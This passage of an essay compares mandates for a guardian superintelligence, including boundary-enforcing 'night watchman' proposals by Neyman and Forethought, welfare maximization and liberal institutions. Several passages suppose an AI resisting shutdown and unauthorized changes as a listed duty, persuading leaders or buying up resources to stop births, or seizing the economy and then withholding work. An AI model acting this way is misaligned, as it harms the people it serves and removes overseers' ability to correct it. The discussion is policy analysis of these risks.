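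Formal definitions could still be useful once engineers have decided to protect a person's brain from outside control, because a precise definition could help them check whether an AI complies. They would be measuring something they had already decided to care about, just as engineers measure decibels to protect people's ears.

### Would other minds agree?

Critch has another reason to think that boundaries are more than a local taste. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* includes a passage from his March 2023 post *Acausal normalcy*. "Acausal" here refers to agents that never affect one another, perhaps because they live too far apart, but can reason about how the others would behave. Critch imagines them as a society whose members could arrive at the same norms separately. He thinks values about respecting boundaries are probably "pretty normal" in this society, though he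 says he can't give a complete answer about which human values are.

Nobody can survey this society, so the claim depends on how plausible it seems that very different minds would all find such norms useful. Even if they did, they might agree on the norms only in general terms. The monks and farmers in the valley disagreed about ten sacks of grain even though they all believed that people should respect what belongs to others.

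Such agreement would also leave the problem of domination unsolved, which D'Alessandro thought supporters of boundaries should study along with Nozick. A watchman that enters a house only to stop a murder still dominates the people inside if the watchman's owners could later give it different orders.

### What a welfare maximizer would do

Critch and Dalrymple were reacting against maximization, and the most familiar thing to maximize is welfare. A guardian that maximized welfare would choose whichever action produced the most total well-being. It would cure cancer as readily as it would stop a pandemic. It would feed someone who was hungry because nobody would hire him, and it would take money from a billionaire to do so if the billionaire lost less well-being than the hungry person gained. It would enforce boundaries only when that made people better off.

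Before a guardian AI could maximize welfare, its designers would have to decide what welfare is. Suppose Jim spends his evenings drunk, watching bad television. If welfare is pleasure, and Jim would get more pleasure from Mozart, the guardian has a reason to change his tastes. If welfare is getting what one wants, the guardian should perhaps buy him a bigger television. If welfare includes friendship and achievement whether or not Jim wants them, the guardian should get him out of the house.

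The designers must also decide whose welfare counts, and how much. Suppose a farm's cheap eggs give four people 5 units of welfare a day each, while each of its 10,000 caged hens loses 1 unit a day. If a hen's welfare counts a thousandth as much as a person's, the farm produces 20 units of benefit and 10 of harm, and the guardian leaves it open. If a hen's welfare counts a hundredth as much, the harm is 100 units, and the guardian closes the farm.

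Finally, maximizing welfare requires a rule for combining the welfare of different people. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, and a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of a trillion. A guardian that maximized the total would choose the trillion people with barely worthwhile lives, while one that maximized the average would choose the smaller population. A mandate to maximize welfare is therefore no more neutral than a list of boundaries.

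The great advantage of a welfare maximizer is that it can respond to suffering inside a protected domain, even when nobody has caused it. It would help the man in Raz's pit, a deer starving in winter, or a person with severe depression who can't bring herself to ask for help. The designers of a boundary-only guardian could add rights to cover such cases, but they would have to anticipate each one, whereas a welfare maximizer would look for them.

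The main danger is that a small error in the goal would affect everything. Suppose the guardian measures well-being by a brain signal that matches what people value in 99 out of 100 ordinary situations. The mistake would hardly matter in ordinary life, but the guardian searches for whatever gives the highest reading, and that may be a situation where the signal is wrong. If a good day gives a reading of 10 and a brain electrode gives 1,000, the guardian has a reason to put electrodes into everybody.

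Maximizing even a correct measure of welfare could be terrible for us. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If a machine could produce the same amount of pleasure on 1 watt, the energy that sustains humanity would produce a hundred times as much pleasure in machines. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) compares this with Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips. He points out that utilitarianism, given enough power, would in theory also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms.

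D'Alessandro discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's compromise of reserving a small part of the universe for human flourishing, even if this slightly reduced total value. This compromise seems wise, but it puts a boundary around humanity that the guardian is not allowed to cross, even to increase welfare.

### People who like paperclips

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two reasons to fear an AI with different values. One is that it might kill us and take our things. The other is that it might gain enough influence, without attacking anyone, to decide what becomes of the universe. To separate these reasons, he imagines a group of law-abiding, friendly people whose main wish is to make paperclips. They keep boxes of paperclips in their backyards, and the richer ones own warehouses.

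A welfare maximizer would want to put the warehouses to better use. Carlsmith calls this a "meddling preference" because it concerns what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. A liberal should leave the paperclip makers alone, just as she would leave Mormons and stamp collectors alone. Carlsmith thinks much the same applies to a peaceful alien civilization that makes only paperclips, as long as nobody there is suffering.

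He then supposes that the paperclip makers are more productive than everyone else and gradually become dominant by honest trade. If they begin with 1 percent of all wealth, and the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's grows by 3 percent a year, they will own half of everything after about 155 years. They never rob anyone, and other people keep large, secure backyards, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it is more like losing a race to settle empty land than being invaded, and that it doesn't justify the same kind of force as an invasion. Unlike a welfare maximizer, a boundary-only guardian bases its decisions on this distinction.

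Carlsmith says he isn't presenting liberalism as a fully "neutral arbiter", and that drawing its lines probably requires specifically human values. He doesn't know exactly when something comes to belong to somebody, whether wild animals have rights to their territory, or whether one may tax rich paperclip makers to help many poor people who prefer staples. He also doubts that this ethic is natural enough for many other kinds of agents to converge on it, which makes him less hopeful than Critch.

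He would also extend tolerance further than many people would like. If we already share the world with intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally, he thinks it would be speciesist to exclude them merely because they aren't human. He is even open to tolerating AIs that may not be conscious. A guardian built on his version of liberalism might therefore protect many more beings than one whose designers counted only humans.

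### Freedom without a single guardian

A writer who builds on Carlsmith's essay draws a sharper contrast between "utilitarianism", his term for maximizing welfare, and "liberalism", his term for giving everyone a sphere that others may not violate. In his view, nearly every great moral advance of modern times served both. The abolition of slavery, for instance, ended enormous misery and gave people control of their own bodies. Freedom usually promotes welfare because people know their own circumstances better than any official does.

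He expects the two ideals to diverge when technology becomes powerful enough. A superintelligence might know better than a person what would make her happy, and a welfare maximizer would then lose one of its main reasons to let her choose. He also fears that AI will by default do more for control than for freedom, so he wants engineers to work on technologies that protect people's spheres, such as encryption, vaccines that people could make at home, and AI systems that run privately for their users.

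His doubts about boundaries go further than Carlsmith's in some respects. He notes that technology changes what it is safe to let people own. Giving everyone a huge amount of computing power may be fine today, but they might later use it to torture simulated people. Enforcing rights also requires some central power, which everyone who seeks power will try to capture. And if some ways of life are better than others at gaining power, they may eventually become strong enough to violate everyone else's boundaries, so complete freedom could destroy itself. He adds that making rights impossible to change is a kind of lock-in.

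These are good reasons to worry about a guardian AI in particular, since it would concentrate all enforcement in one place. The writer would prefer many independent protections. But one reader pointed out that unbreakable encryption could hide the torture of simulated beings, much as perfect defenses would protect a hell polis. A guardian could keep the power to look inside, but then everyone's privacy would depend on its restraint.

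### Dangerous prohibitions

D'Alessandro argues that even if maximizing welfare is dangerous, a list of prohibitions is not necessarily safe. Many duty-based moral theories hold that harming someone is much worse than failing to benefit them. An AI that took this seriously could argue as follows.

1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit.
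3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are far greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of a typical life are not far greater than its harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

For example, if benefits must be ten times as large as harms, a life with 300 units of pleasure and 100 of pain fails the test, although most people would be glad to live it. Another version of the argument relies on consent, because being born exposes a child to serious harms and nobody can ask the child beforehand.

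An AI that reached this conclusion might not need to attack anyone. D'Alessandro suggests that it could persuade a few leaders, who would persuade or coerce everybody else. It could also acquire a large share of the resources that civilization depends on and price them so high that few people could afford to support a family. If the AI had bought those resources honestly, a guardian that only enforces boundaries would protect them as the AI's property.

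Taken literally, Dalrymple's scoring rule has a similar weakness. The score depends only on the worst-treated citizen, so having fewer citizens can never lower it and may raise it. An AI might therefore raise the score by discouraging births, which, unlike killing people, would not violate anyone's boundaries. Dalrymple would presumably reject any list of features that allowed humanity to die out, since the purpose of the list is survival, but rejecting it for that reason means adding a goal to the boundaries.

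D'Alessandro says libertarian theories may avoid part of the problem because they mainly forbid using people without their consent, and creating a child doesn't obviously use her. But he finds other gaps in them, such as cases where someone buys up all of a vital resource or designs a deadly virus in his garage. Many libertarians would limit property rights in such cases, but he doubts that a simple principle could block every catastrophe and still protect strong self-ownership.

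A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes another way people could die without any boundary being crossed. An AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops working. The compilation's author replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That would cover an AI with a permanent contract, but not one hired from month to month, which could decline to renew without breaking a promise.

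Even a flat ban on killing needs a limit on acceptable risk, which Nozick found hard to draw. D'Alessandro notes that such a limit also gives an AI no reason to prefer the less harmful of two forbidden actions. If the AI had to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, the limit would forbid both. To choose correctly, the AI would have to compare outcomes, as a welfare maximizer does.

### Leaving it to voluntary exchange

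Mark Miller, a computer security researcher, would rather not give any single AI a mandate. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that civilization is already a superintelligence, made up of people, machines and institutions that make requests of one another. It has no utility function, but because people enter voluntary exchanges only when they expect to benefit, it tends, imperfectly, towards changes that help some people and harm nobody. They recommend strengthening this tendency and spreading advanced AI among many parties that keep one another in check.

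They object to attempts to give one AI the right goal mainly because philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years about what is good, and a plan for survival shouldn't depend on settling the question before the technology arrives. They think that even a successful attempt would produce at best a "Benevolent Dictator". The argument from disagreement is strong against welfare maximization and CEV. It applies less to boundaries, but people have also disagreed about property for thousands of years, and a voluntary exchange can't begin until somebody owns something. Exchanges can also harm people who aren't part of them.

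Peterson and colleagues expect that people's skills may lose most of their economic value once AI surpasses them, while the returns to capital become enormous. For the initial allocation, they suggest giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, as a one-time grant handed out gradually. People who sold their rights early would face the same risks as in the dispute over AI 2040.

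Their system would also need to look inside private spaces. A small laboratory could prepare a biological attack, and they say preventing one would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to humans unless suspect activity meets criteria agreed in advance. They cite ThinThread, an American surveillance program that encrypted data on individuals until a judge found probable cause. The government canceled it shortly before the September 11, 2001 attacks and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

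In its most developed form, their defense against advanced weapons would hold an effective monopoly on force and act against anyone who broke the rules of voluntary interaction. No single institution would control it, which is a real difference from Dalrymple's watchman. But like the watchman, it would enforce boundaries on people who disagreed with the rules.

### Four cases

Applying the mandates to the same cases shows most clearly how they differ. In the first case below, a man runs a simulated mind on his own computer and keeps it in pain. In the second, a company owns the cure for a disease that doesn't spread, and some patients can't pay for it. In the third, a strict religious community shields its children from outside ideas.

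In the last case, 70 of a town's 100 residents want a monument that costs $1,000. The monument is worth $30 to each of them and nothing to everyone else, so the total benefit is $2,100. A boundary-only guardian would still refuse to collect $10 from everyone. A welfare maximizer wouldn't necessarily build it either, because the same $1,000 might do more good as medicine. CEV's answers are the least certain, since they depend on the extrapolation.

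| Case | Boundary-only mandate | CEV | Welfare maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated suffering on private hardware | Stops it only if the simulated mind counts as an agent with its own boundary | Stops it if humanity's extrapolated wishes oppose it, which a selfish majority's might not | Stops it if the mind can suffer, whoever owns the computer |
| A curable disease that doesn't spread | Lets the company refuse to sell, and protects its stock from theft | Provides the cure if people's extrapolated wishes agree on it strongly enough | Provides the cure, and may treat patients who refuse it |
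| A closed community with children | Prevents abuse and lets adults leave, but teaches the children only if they have a right to know about other ways of life | Considers what parents and children would want if they knew more, which may be a life none of them would recognize | Compares the children's likely welfare inside and outside, and may break up the community or help keep it closed |
| A monument most people want | Lets volunteers pay for it on their own land | May build it if the wish survives reflection and few people strongly object | Builds it only if nothing else would produce more welfare for the money |

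## Night-watchman superintelligence: what its designers add

Dalrymple only sketched his night watchman. Two later proposals describe a guardian's duties in much more detail, and both include duties besides enforcing boundaries. Neyman wrote his in 2025 for the years around the first ASI, when states might go to war over who controls it. Forethought published the other in August 2026, for people who leave the Solar System.

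### A treaty between rivals

Neyman, who works on AI alignment, wrote *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* after spending a week at Forethought, which does not endorse it. He assumes engineers have learned to build AIs they can trust, but the United States and China are still racing to build the first artificial superintelligence (ASI). The country that is behind might start a nuclear war to stop its rival from becoming unbeatable. If powerful AI spreads widely instead, a small group could use it to make a deadly virus.

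Neyman would like the rivals to build one ASI together under a treaty. They would agree on a written list of its duties, then inspect its training closely enough to be sure nobody had given it a secret loyalty. He expects it to keep people alive while they work out what to do next, and to settle very little about the long-term future.

| Duty | Purpose | Value behind it | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
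| Stop states from invading one another | Stops a boundary crossing, if states have boundaries | Peace within existing borders | States that claim a neighbor's land, and people who want foreign help against their own government |
| Stop genocide and large-scale bioterror | Stops a boundary crossing | Survival | Hardly anyone, at least openly |
| Watch the world for these threats | Helps stop boundary crossings and protects the guardian | Security | People who put privacy first |
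| Prevent or audit rival ASIs | Protects the guardian | Safety under one dominant power | States that want to defend themselves |
| Improve itself, perhaps earning the money to do so | Protects the guardian, and lets other AIs advance safely | Security and technical progress | Businesses that would have to compete with it |
| Resist shutdown and unauthorized changes | Protects the guardian | Stability | People who want to withdraw their consent |
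| Block early claims to space | Serves another value | Informed consent, and fairness to future people | Countries and companies with the best rockets |
| Prevent lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AIs enforce | Serves another value | An open future | Dictators, and believers who think they already know the final law |
| Prevent underhanded bargaining | Serves another value, unless the threat is to cross a boundary | Fair dealing | States with leverage, and defenders of free speech |

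The rule about bargaining also covers threats that cross no boundary. Bob threatened to cross Ann's boundary by burning her barn. In Neyman's example, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A drawing crosses nobody's boundary, so the watchman needs another reason to forbid the threat. One commenter objects that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does. The designers might allow a threat to stop buying a country's oil and forbid a threat to insult its religion, while a poor country with few believers might prefer the opposite rule.

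To explain the rule about space, Neyman imagines that in 1700 England gave the other great powers parts of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. He thinks we should reject such a treaty today, because the signatories could not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. The same commenter considers the rule unnecessary, citing the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided much of the world between them. The two countries often renegotiated the treaty, and other countries mostly ignored it.

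Those claims lapsed because nobody could enforce them. An ASI that protected property could enforce a foolish treaty for a million years, so the better it is at protecting boundaries, the more it matters which claims it accepts.

### A watchman for every colony

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* deals with colonies too far apart for a central government to police. It cites an observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. News of a conquest in the Andromeda galaxy would take more than 2 million years to reach Earth. Forethought therefore wants every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry an ASI that can stop a crime on the spot.

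The ASI would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony and enforce a short universal code that requires people to respect property rights and forbids them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. One way to destroy the universe might be false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle it reaches. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that a civilization with the most advanced possible technology could deliberately cause such decay.

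| Duty | Purpose | Value behind it | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce property rights | Stops a boundary crossing, once someone has decided who owns what | Secure ownership | People who think nobody may own space |
| Ban acts that could destroy the universe | Stops a boundary crossing before it happens | Survival | Scientists who consider a banned experiment safe |
| Ban astronomical suffering | Stops a boundary crossing only if the victims have boundaries | Welfare | People who think software cannot suffer |
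| Enforce anti-racing rules | Serves another value | Avoiding waste, and keeping values that favor only growth from winning | Colonists who want to expand quickly |
| Stay dominant, and put a copy on every departing probe | Protects the guardian | Security | Colonists who left Earth to escape government |
| Monitor industry and audit computing | Protects the guardian and detects forbidden acts | Security | People who put privacy first |
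| Enforce contracts between star systems, if the parties ask | Stops a boundary crossing, since a cheat takes what the other party gave up on conditions | Voluntary exchange | Descendants who never signed |
| Collect taxes for public goods (Forethought says "maybe") | Serves another value, and is itself a boundary crossing | Shared goods | Libertarians, and people who don't want the goods |
| Accept new rules from legitimate authorities | Serves another value | Collective self-government | Outvoted minorities |

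Even the first duty would require the watchman to take a side on whether anyone may own parts of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay from a left-wing British think tank, lawyers used to read this as a ban on all appropriation, but supporters of the commercial space industry now say that it may bind only states. People who accept the older reading believe that space belongs to everyone. If the watchman turned them away from a private asteroid, it would be protecting a boundary they don't recognize.

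The contracts would make new kinds of trade possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to make "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, if Andy in Andromeda runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep making hedonium for 2 million years before he finds out. A watchman in Andromeda could check on Andy from the beginning.

Forethought says the watchmen must be 100 percent reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures, across all colonies and all time, should be far below one. A billion galaxies with a million colonies each would contain 10¹⁵ colonies, so even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of failure in each would mean one expected failure.

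### Who has a boundary in Taiwan?

The effect of Neyman's possible exception for Taiwan would depend heavily on its wording. If it only kept the watchman out of a Chinese invasion, Taiwan and its allies could still fight back. If it classed Taiwan as Chinese territory, the watchman would have to treat American ships that came to help as invaders and destroy their weapons. Either way, about 23 million people would lose a protection that other countries kept, because a powerful state wanted their land.

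A commenter asks what the watchman would do if China sent police officers, rather than an army, into Taiwan to arrest people. Whether the officers had crossed a boundary would depend on which government had authority there, which the two sides dispute.

The commenter also wonders who could intervene when a state brutally oppresses its own people. Neyman's watchman would stop a genocide, but suppose a government only jails its opponents and closes their newspapers. If the watchman protects the state's boundary, it will keep out a neighboring country that sends troops to free the prisoners. If it protects each prisoner's boundary, it will have to free them itself and end up policing every government on Earth, which is far more than Neyman has in mind.

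Neyman's model for such compromises is the American constitution, which barred Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808. Enslaved people had no delegates at the convention that wrote it, and Taiwan might similarly have no delegates at the treaty talks.

For questions the treaty doesn't answer, Neyman suggests a court-like panel. The watchman could also simulate such a panel, or work out a fair bargain in which each power counts in proportion to its strength. He admits that this last idea needs a better specification. As it stands, it would favor strong powers like China and the United States much more than Taiwan.

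### Bargaining without war

A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* points out that war is the last resort in today's politics, so banning it changes how much each country can demand.

Suppose one country holds a gas field worth $100 billion and another country wants it. If they fought, each would have an even chance of winning the field and would lose $20 billion in the war, so each could expect $30 billion from fighting. A deal would save them $40 billion between them. If they split that saving equally, each ends up with $50 billion.

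Now a guardian forbids the war and protects what each country already holds. The first country can keep the whole field, worth $100 billion, and the second has nothing to bargain with. The second country would have done better even in a war, so it has good reason to reject the guardian.

The two countries could fix this by dividing the field equally in the treaty that creates the guardian. Without a guardian, if the chance of war were 25 percent, each country could expect 0.75 × $50 billion + 0.25 × $30 billion, or $45 billion. With the treaty, each gets $50 billion for certain. But they would have to settle the dispute before building the guardian, and Neyman wanted a guardian so that countries could put off such questions until they were safer and wiser.

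A strong country has no moral claim to whatever it could seize, so it would be odd to call the ban unfair simply because it helps the weak. But present owners may also have got their property by force, and a guardian that protects whatever people hold when it starts favors the last conquerors over everyone who might have challenged them later. The commenter thinks that present property rights without war would probably be a reasonable fallback on Earth, but finds it hard to do something similar for space, which has no present owners.

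There are several possible fallbacks for space.

- If nobody may leave Earth without a general agreement, a country that cares little about space can demand a high price for its signature.
- If the first to arrive may keep what they find, the country with the best rockets has no need to agree to anything else.
- If every person gets an equal share, populous countries can afford to wait.

The watchman has to follow some rule when negotiations fail. Whoever chooses that rule decides much of the outcome of the negotiations in advance, even if the watchman never takes part in them.

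### How much the watchman must see

Neyman wants "minimally intrusive surveillance". He thinks an ASI could easily notice an army preparing to invade, and detect bioterrorists without much more difficulty. Forethought expects its watchmen to need fairly extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial facility in a star system. It admits this may make the future worse for people with certain ideas of freedom, self-determination or privacy.

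Forethought compares its audits of computing to Nick Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that everyone would wear so that the authorities could spot anyone making a catastrophic weapon. It hopes that watchmen will need to monitor only large-scale technology. That seems plausible for interstellar probes, which probably require factories, but less plausible for detecting suffering. Forethought notes that, from space, a computer making hedonium would probably look much like one running copies of Earl. A computer running tortured minds might look the same, so a watchman would have to find out what people were running on their machines. People who kept private files, such as diaries, on those machines would have to trust the watchman to ignore them.

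One commenter on Neyman's proposal thinks AI inspectors could be more discreet than human ones, because people could erase everything from an AI's memory except its official report. Another replies that nobody should trust a promise to search only for biological weapons, since officials will be tempted to use the same searches for other purposes.

Forethought agrees that no present government should have this power. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AIs that provably enforce a narrow code and do nothing else, and would probably oppose the proposal if engineers could not do this. The watchmen could also monitor some activities more closely than others. They might miss a few people who don't pay their taxes, but they would have to prevent every private experiment with vacuum decay.

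Strong guarantees would reassure people who fear misuse of the information, but not someone who objects to any uninvited observer. That person may consider the observation itself a boundary crossing, and a guardian that only enforces boundaries would then need an exception for its own inspections.

### A few extra duties, perhaps for a while

Neyman and Forethought can defend the additions without claiming they are neutral. Some are hard to avoid. A watchman that let anyone build a stronger ASI would soon be unable to protect boundaries, so people who want boundaries enforced have a reason to let it protect itself as well. Other additions mostly postpone decisions. If the watchman keeps companies off a galaxy for fifty years, people can still sell it to them later, but they may never get the galaxy back from a company that is already there.

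There is a liberal case for such restrictions. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that limiting the freedom of people alive now can plausibly be justified when it secures the freedom of future people, for example by mitigating climate change. He expects the two to conflict less often than one might fear. Still, a delay is not neutral between everyone's plans, because a sect that believes God has told it to settle another star in this generation would lose its only chance to do so.

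Both proposals would let people change the guardian's instructions. Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers to amend the watchman's duties or retire it. He would not name the United States or China, since they may be unimportant in a hundred years, but he hasn't worked out how to identify the major powers. A consensus rule also gives each of them a veto. In the gas-field example, the country that kept the whole field would have a $50 billion incentive to oppose changing the watchman.

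Forethought suggests that a vote of everyone might add a new prohibition. It calls its proposal a lock-in event. It warns that a long code that is hard to change may stop moral and social progress, while a code that is short or easy to change may let dangerous people find a loophole or rewrite it. Very distant colonies would eventually be stuck with the version they had, because the expansion of the universe would prevent new messages from reaching them. At that point, the watchmen could switch themselves off, since a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others, but then nobody would prevent astronomical suffering inside a galaxy.

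A fault in the watchmen could be as permanent as a fault in the code. If every colony uses the same design, and that design has a 1 percent chance of a serious bug, there is a 1 percent chance that all the colonies have it. With 100 independent designs, each with the same 1 percent chance, they would almost never all fail together. But the chance that at least one has a bug rises to 63 percent, and one rogue colony might be enough to destroy the rest. Neyman instead proposes dividing the work inside the watchman among three AIs. One would choose an action, another would check that the rules permit it, and the third would carry it out.

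Forethought also calls its proposal a platform on which people could build many kinds of government. Neyman likewise says his watchman would let countries form a world government as long as nobody coerced them. But a country that expects the others to pay for clean air or scientific research can refuse to join, as a household can refuse to pay for the flood wall. The platform therefore makes a loose federation easier to build than a government with the power to tax everyone.

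### Markets and elections instead

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, would rather adapt the institutions that liberal countries already have. By liberalism they mean markets under democratic government, including taxes, redistribution and laws against monopolies. They don't discuss a night watchman, but much of their argument counts against one.

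Goldstein and Salib are suspicious of any permanent concentration of power. An earlier paper on lock-in imagined a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power. They reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that democracies promise their citizens not to create one. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers make it harder for anyone to become dominant. A night watchman would have military dominance from the start, so people would have to give up this protection to build it.

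Democracy also makes mistakes easier to correct. Voters may not know which policy is best, but they can see when things are going badly and vote the government out. They can't vote out a watchman that can be amended only if every major power agrees.

They also make an argument about incentives. Suppose a ruler has $1,000 to spend in a country of 1,000 people and could use it for a public good worth $5 to each person. If he needs only ten supporters to stay in power, he can win them more cheaply with gifts of up to $100 each. If he needs 501, he can give them only about $2 each, so he does better to provide the public good. A watchman doesn't need any supporters, so it will fund public goods only if somebody has told it to.

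Goldstein and Salib also use an economic model in which the threat of revolution leads the rich to share power. The rich could promise to pay the poor more but might break that promise once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes it believable. If a guardian prevented every violent uprising, the rich would lose this reason to share, just as the country with the gas field lost its reason to make a deal. Poor people who could already vote would then be in a far better position than those who could not.

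The two scholars disagree directly with Neyman about space. They worry less about early claims because first owners often don't keep their lead. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, but neither dominates world markets today. The scholars favor dividing resources into medium-sized private holdings, even if the first to arrive get them, and consider both common ownership and equal shares for everyone illiberal. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* gives a reason to doubt the comparison with past companies: people without property used to be able to get ahead by working, but they may not be able to if AI does all the work.

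Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a society can put off large decisions while it reflects, as Neyman hopes. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year will be more than 360 times as large after 200 years. To keep such growth from forcing it to decide early, a society might have to ban space settlement and AI development, and they think such bans would be illiberal. A watchman that kept everyone out of space for two centuries would be enforcing the ban on settlement.

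Goldstein and Salib's case is weakest where one person can harm everybody. They argue that most externalities are local, like a car crash, and that easier bargaining will help people handle them. But nobody can bargain with a distant colony that is about to set off vacuum decay, or sue it afterwards. They picture self-governing planets under a few shared constitutional rules, but don't explain how anyone would enforce those rules from another galaxy.

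They compare two strategies in a thought experiment. In the first, a well-meaning group seizes power and has a 20 percent chance of reaching half the value of the best possible future, so its expected value is 10 percent. In the second, liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45 percent. The liberal strategy is clearly better on these numbers. But if there were an 80 percent chance that some unsupervised colony would destroy everything, the liberal strategy's expected value would fall to 9 percent, slightly below that of seizing power.

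AI could also weaken the institutions they want to keep. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, an interview about the paper, they discuss how loyal AI soldiers and officials could let an autocrat rule without human supporters, so he would no longer need to please 501 people, or even ten. Neyman's watchman is meant to prevent this kind of dictatorship, so it might protect democracies as well as limit them.

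Elections would need new rules if AIs could vote. Someone who could afford to make 9 billion AIs with his own opinions would outvote all 8 billion humans. Under Forethought's proposal, he might then rewrite the code of every watchman that could still receive an update. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a particular person, capping the share of votes AIs can hold, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. They would put many of these rules in a constitution so an ordinary majority could not change them.
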